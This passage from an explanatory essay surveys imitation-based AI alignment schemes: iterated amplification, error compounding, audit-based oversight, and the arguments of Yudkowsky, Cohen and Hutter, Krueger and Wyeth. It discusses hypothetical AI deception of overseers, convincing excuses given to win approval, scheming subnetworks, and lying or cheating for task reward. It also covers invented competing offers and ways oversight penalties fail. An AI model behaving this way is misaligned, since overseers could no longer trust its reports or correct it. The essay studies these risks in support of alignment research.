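Imitative amplification therefore needs models that faithfully imitate H, and later H's teams, over the whole range of questions they might face. If the models succeed at tasks without imitating faithfully, the team may still do excellent work, but it is no longer a tree of people. We could then predict little about the team's behavior from knowing how H behaves.

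### Small errors in a large team

Suppose the answer about Lisbon is right only if all 20 parts are right, and each copy gets its part right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the whole answer is right about 36% of the time ($0.95^{20}$). A faithful copy of this team will also be right about 36% of the time. If the next job needs 20 such answers, all 400 parts must be right, and the chance of that is about one in 800 million. This is a worst case, since H would notice some of the wrong answers and others wouldn't matter.

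Alex Zhu describes a remedy in *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views. *Reliability amplification* combines agents that are right, say, 80% of the time into a group that is right much more often. A simple way to do this is to ask five copies and take the majority answer, which is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.8^k\,0.2^{5-k} \approx 0.94$$

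If each copy is right 95% of the time, the majority answer from five copies is right 99.9% of the time. Using five copies takes five times the work, but all 20 parts of the Lisbon question are then right 98% of the time.

These figures again assume independent errors, but copies of one model tend to fail on the same questions.

| Why each copy is right 80% of the time | Majority of five is right |
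|---|---|
| Its errors are all independent | 94% |
| It is always wrong on one question in ten, and its other errors are independent | 89% |
| It is always wrong on one question in five | 80% |

The middle row probably describes current assistants best, since Kelly and colleagues found both kinds of error. In that row, even a thousand copies could be right at most 90% of the time.

Making the copies more faithful wouldn't stop them from sharing the same mistakes. Five perfect copies of H would all forget that the client's office closes on Fridays. Copies of five different people would make more varied mistakes, but training them would require records from all five people.

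Some inputs could also do more damage than an ordinary mistake. Zhu mentions strangely compelling arguments that might make a group of well-meaning agents "go insane". Christiano uses the term *security amplification* for reducing the number of such inputs. An imperfect copy may be vulnerable to inputs that H would ignore, and identical copies would all be vulnerable to the same inputs.

Repeated distillation adds another risk. If each round had an independent 1% chance of losing something important about how H behaves, the chance of getting through 100 rounds without a loss would be about 37%.

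### A test on toy problems

Errors don't have to build up like this if each model can learn its part of the job almost perfectly. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested the loop on five small algorithmic tasks. In one, the model had to find the shortest distance between two points in a 64-point network. In another, it had to find where an item ends up after the same shuffle is repeated up to 64 times.

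A hand-written program replaced H. It broke each question into easier ones, passed them to the current model and combined the answers. A second model learned to imitate this program, so that the researchers didn't have to call it every time. The main model answered at random at first, then learned to answer the questions that needed no help, and then the ones that built on those.

The loop learned all five tasks and was at most modestly slower than a model trained directly on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split up questions, whereas direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers. It also used about twice as much computation per question.

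This is good evidence that the loop can be stable without anyone supplying correct answers. But the program never made a mistake in splitting a question, and each question had one correct answer, which makes near-perfect copying much easier than it would be with H's emails. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks. They also say the trained model may solve a problem completely differently from the team. The tests measured task success, so they did not establish whether a distilled model still behaves like its demonstrator.

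### Almost a person

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky agrees that exact imitation would be valuable, because an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be equally trustworthy. It would also avoid a problem he expects with other kinds of training. Suppose developers reward a model for writing a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can easily check that the program solves the cube, but not that it does nothing else, such as secretly using the computer's memory to transmit phone signals, which is much harder to check. A trustworthy person wouldn't add hidden behavior like that, so an exact copy wouldn't either.

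Yudkowsky objects that nobody knows how quickly this protection disappears as the imitation becomes less exact. He thinks it depends on the kind of error. He would still trust a model not to hide anything in the program if it were exactly like Christiano but five IQ points less intelligent. If the model's output were merely close to a person's by some numerical measure, a clever adversary could fit a harmful change into the small remaining difference. A model that had only passed a Turing test would offer no protection against things a human judge can't detect.

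Kelly and colleagues' tests showed that the mistakes of current assistants differ from those of a slightly less able person. A pure imitator, trained without rewards, might make mistakes more like a person's, but somebody would have to show that those mistakes were harmless.

Yudkowsky adds that it is harder to imitate someone exactly than to outperform them. Building a Go program that beats the nineteenth-century master Shusaku is easier than building one whose play a scholar can't tell from his. Likewise, a person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An exact imitator of people might therefore have to be more capable than any person, and its developers would need some reason to trust it before using it to build anything safe.

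He also doubts that many copies of a person, each working for a single day, could do what one person does over years. He asks how people who know only arithmetic, and can learn algebra by the end of the day, could invent an advanced method for training neural networks. They might do it by following instructions that none of them understood, but then their good intentions would have no influence on the result. If Byrnes is right that imitation can't reproduce learning over weeks, developers probably couldn't solve this problem just by running the copies for longer. Christiano replied that he and Yudkowsky disagree about how far people can divide up intellectual work, and hoped to settle the question with experiments on simple tasks.

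Christiano largely agreed that exact imitation wasn't plausible, and he didn't intend to rely on it. He expected imperfect imitators to "mess up all over the place", and wanted a system in which these mistakes would make them less useful but not dangerous.

### Putting the weight on rewards and oversight

Zhu's FAQ explains how Christiano hoped to achieve this. Most of the agent's *alignment*, meaning that it is trying to help its operator, is supposed to come from training with rewards. Imitation serves mainly to give the new agent a workable starting point. The FAQ describes it as a common misconception that the scheme consists only of enlarging a team, imitating it and repeating.

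In this version, the team rates the new agent's actions and asks it to explain them. The team usually does this with little effort, but at random intervals it audits the agent thoroughly and severely punishes any sign of deception. The new agent should be more capable than the model the team was built from but less capable than the whole team, so that the team can understand what the agent is doing.

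A simple calculation shows what the audits must achieve. Let $c$ be the chance of getting caught, $g$ the reward an agent gains by deceiving the team and $P$ the penalty. Deception doesn't pay if

$$cP > (1-c)\,g$$

If the team audits 1% of actions and always detects deception, the penalty for deception has to be more than 99 times the gain from it. If audits detect only half the deceptions, the penalty has to be more than 199 times the gain. No penalty is large enough to deter deception that the team can't detect. Christiano considered it a major open problem to get an agent to explain its thinking understandably.

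This reply answers much of Yudkowsky's objection, because the agent no longer has to be an exact copy. It also makes Cotra's assumption less important. A[0] has to be useful and honest enough to start the process, and today's assistants may be closer to that than to copying H. But the scheme gives up the main benefit of imitation.

Hubinger distinguishes imitative amplification from *approval-based amplification*, which trains a model to produce whatever a person helped by the model would approve of most. Suppose H's assistant has failed to find a hotel for the conference. Under imitative amplification, the best answer is the one H's team would have given, which is presumably that the search failed. Under the approval-based version, the best answer is the one H rates most highly, which might be a convincing excuse.

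Perfect imitative amplification leads to HCH, a tree of people, while perfect approval-based amplification leads to a tree in which people alternate with models that maximize approval. Nobody knows what the second tree would do, and people's approval is often easy to manipulate. One compromise is to have the person write an answer first and then rate how close the model's answer is to it. But the person would still have to read the model's answer to rate it, and could be swayed by it.

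The distinction is less sharp in practice. H's team might be able to solve a difficult problem only by searching through many possible answers for the one it likes best, and the imitative version would then have the same danger. Hubinger also describes a version that keeps imitation as the training objective and adds oversight only as a check. Whenever the target of imitation changes, H inspects the current model for signs of deception, with that model's help. This preserves more of the original argument, though it still requires close imitation.

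In the approval-based version, the loop can keep running as long as the team judges that the model's tasks succeeded. Its safety depends entirely on how well the team can judge, because a model that fools the team gets the same reward as one that satisfies it honestly.

Byrnes nearly reverses the division of labour in Zhu's FAQ. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argues that current language models are mostly well-behaved because they imitate human text, and nice people in that text usually aren't planning a betrayal. Rewards for approval remove rude or incoherent behaviour, but they reinforce real and pretended niceness alike. He thinks rewards for completing tasks are worse because they favour anything that works, including lying and cheating.

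Byrnes bases this partly on users' reports that newer reasoning models lied more than earlier ones, which is weak evidence. He also isn't sure whether better reward design could eliminate the problem. His argument still matters for anyone who plans to start the loop with a current assistant, because developers may have raised the assistant's task success by weakening the human-like behaviour that made imitation attractive.

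### Are imitators safe because people are?

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, think a very good imitator of humans is very unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they had it. A model that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of anyone. Training pushes a model towards being indistinguishable from people, so they think anyone who predicts that it will produce such a poor imitator needs a rigorous argument.

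Cohen and Hutter reply to six such arguments. One is that a model might contain a part with goals of its own, which imitates people during training only so that it can act freely later. They answer that this part would have nothing useful to do during training, because another part of the network would have to predict what a person would do, and the scheming part would merely approve the prediction. "A rock could do that," they write. They expect training to put the scheming part's parameters to better use, however that part tries to protect itself.

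Critics have pointed out that nobody has records of how people behave when they are able to take over the world. If an imitator had that ability, it would be extrapolating to a situation that no demonstrator has faced. This is a fair objection to applying the argument to a vast team of fast copies, but it matters less for a single copy of H, which would be no more able to take over the world than H is.

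Cohen and Hutter's argument requires indistinguishability in a stricter sense than a Turing test does. The model must act like a person in everything it does, including what a judge in a five-minute conversation would never see. The argument doesn't require fidelity to H, since a copy of nearly anyone would do. Task success alone isn't enough, because a model can succeed by means that no human would use. The conclusion is also limited to extinction, so a copy that met their standard could still send a client's budget to the wrong person.

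### Planning without human limits

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), AI researcher David Krueger argues that a model that imitates people well will probably learn to plan, because people's decisions come partly from planning. It won't plan exactly as people do, and the differences could be dangerous. People plan over a limited period and are satisfied with limited success, but the model might learn to plan without those limits.

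For example, suppose H looks for a cheaper hotel for an hour and then gives up. A model could infer that H wants to minimise hotel costs, because that rule is simpler than minimising them until the search becomes tedious. The model might then keep searching all night, or invent a competing offer to get a discount. Krueger was very uncertain how much this matters. He acknowledged that imitation mistakes might be relatively harmless, and that developers might be able to limit a model's ability to plan this way.

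Cohen and Hutter reply that H's records would rule out the dangerous version, a model that plans without limits. Such a model would predict that H searches all night, but the records show that H stops after an hour. The model could still fit the records if it treated H as an ordinary person in most situations and a perfect planner in a few, but that theory is more complicated, so they see no reason training would favor it. They add that ordinary human competence is nothing like taking over the world to guarantee a hotel booking.

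Krueger called this a very good argument when Cohen first made it, but wasn't sure it was decisive. He thought a neural network might learn to plan in general before it learned the human limits, and be dangerous in between. Developers could reduce this risk by keeping the model from acting until training was over. Limits that rarely show in the records would be harder to deal with. For example, if H has never had the chance to read a competitor's confidential emails, the records can't show that H would refuse to.

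### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an imitator designed for cases like this. It keeps a list of possible demonstrators, each with a weight that reflects how well it fits H's past actions. Before acting, it considers every candidate whose weight is not negligible. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these candidates gives it, and uses the probability left over to ask H. In symbols,

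$$\pi_{\text{imitator}}(a \mid h) = \min_{\pi \in \Pi_\alpha} \pi(a \mid h), \qquad \theta = 1 - \sum_a \pi_{\text{imitator}}(a \mid h)$$

where $h$ is everything that has happened so far, $\Pi_\alpha$ is the set of serious candidates and $\theta$ is the chance of asking.

In the example of the client who wants to move Tuesday's call, suppose three candidates remain and the first is the true H.

| | Moves the call | Asks the client | Offers two slots |
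|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 (the true H) | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Candidate 2 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Candidate 3 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Imitator acts without asking H | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Overall, including H's choices | 64% | 24% | 12% |

The imitator acts by itself 80% of the time and asks H the other 20%, so $\theta$ is 0.2. As long as the true H is among the candidates, the probability that the imitator takes any given action without asking is no higher than the probability that H would take it. When H's answers are included, no action is more than $1+\theta$, or 1.2, times as likely as it would be with H doing the job alone. As the candidates come to agree, $\theta$ falls and this factor approaches 1.

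The paper proves that the imitator asks less and less often over time, and that the true H very probably stays among the serious candidates. When H does stay, any event that would be unlikely with H in charge has a limited probability under the imitator. Nobody has to list the dangerous events in advance. Unlike most earlier results, the theorem doesn't require independent days or a fresh start after each mistake. This suits office work because, as Cohen, Hutter and Nanda note, a relationship with a client "cannot be rebooted".

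The simulated example is close to H's job. An employee of an expensive travel agency chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. Each choice consists of four yes-or-no decisions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, and each client wants a particular mixture over time. A client leaves once there is strong enough evidence that the choices don't follow that mixture. The imitator began with 531,441 possible demonstrators. Over 32,768 time steps, which should have brought about 12,300 client requests, it asked the employee for help an average of about 487 times, or on roughly 4% of requests. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

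The theorem requires the true H to be on the list from the start. In principle the list can include every computer program. Since a candidate may depend on the whole history, the list can even include an H who learns about foreign sales taxes in the spring. But no computer could keep track of such a list, and a neural network trained in the usual way doesn't provide one. The result shows what a cautious imitator could achieve, but nobody knows how to build one for a real office.

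This scheme needs the imitator to imitate H faithfully across the whole range of H's work, but not from the start, because the imitator can fill the gaps by asking H. The theorem doesn't apply to a model that only has a high success rate. Such a model could succeed by taking actions H would never take, which the imitator is designed to avoid.

The imitator's caution is also useful when developers add rewards. A common precaution is to penalise a reward-trained model for behaving differently from an imitator, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025) that this precaution becomes unreliable for an advanced model when the imitator is an ideal statistical predictor of the trusted person.

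If H would never invent a competing hotel offer, a model that did so would be infinitely far from H in KL divergence. But an imitator with limited records can't be certain about H, and might give the lie a probability of one in a thousand. A model that told the lie every time would then diverge from the imitator by only $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9, and a large enough reward would outweigh that. Current systems are too weak to show this exact failure, although an experiment with a language model gave some evidence that it could matter in practice. The paper's theoretical alternative is to rule out anything the trusted person might not do. An imitator that uses the lowest probability could enforce this rule if someone can make it practical, because it gives no probability to an action the true H would never take.

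### Copying someone who has an adviser

Wyeth proposed a scheme in 2025 that uses imitation differently. A trustworthy person works with an AI adviser slightly more intelligent than they are, under strict rules about which advice they may use. For example, the adviser might only be allowed to prove statements the person has chosen, with software checking every proof. It could then manipulate the person only by withholding a proof. Developers would then train a successor to imitate the person and adviser together. The successor would replace the person and work with a still more intelligent adviser, and the process would repeat.

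Wyeth's plan gets its extra ability from the advisers, which developers can train in any way they like, rather than from more copies, as in iterated amplification. Imitation has to preserve the person's values from one round to the next, and Wyeth relies on Cohen and Hutter for the claim that this step is safe. He acknowledges that imitation isn't yet faithful enough and that most of the mathematics behind the rules still has to be worked out. He put the chance of catastrophic failure at around 25% even if everyone did everything right. He later doubted that the plan would work as it stands, partly because it is hard to limit how much an adviser based on a language model can do.

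Byrnes objected that the first successor would already have lost the person's ability to keep learning, and he thinks the plan couldn't recover from that loss. Developers could restore the ability by adding another method of learning, such as training with rewards. But Cohen and Hutter's argument covers only models that imitate, and the added learning could change the successor's goals. Wyeth hopes to copy the person's way of learning as well. That would keep the plan within the safety argument, but Byrnes thinks this kind of imitation is impractical.

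Byrnes also asked why anyone who could imitate a person that well would need the rest of the plan, since they could run a million copies at 100 times human speed and have them work on AI safety. Wyeth replied that this would probably cost much more than easier ways of getting the same capability, and that a copy might not stay faithful to the person over a thousand subjective years.

Wyeth's scheme requires more from imitation than any of the others. The successor must be faithful to the person's judgment and values, including when it learns new things and deals with advisers no human has met. A successor that only succeeded at tasks might use the advice very well, but nobody would know whether it still shared the person's values when it chose which advice to accept from the next adviser.
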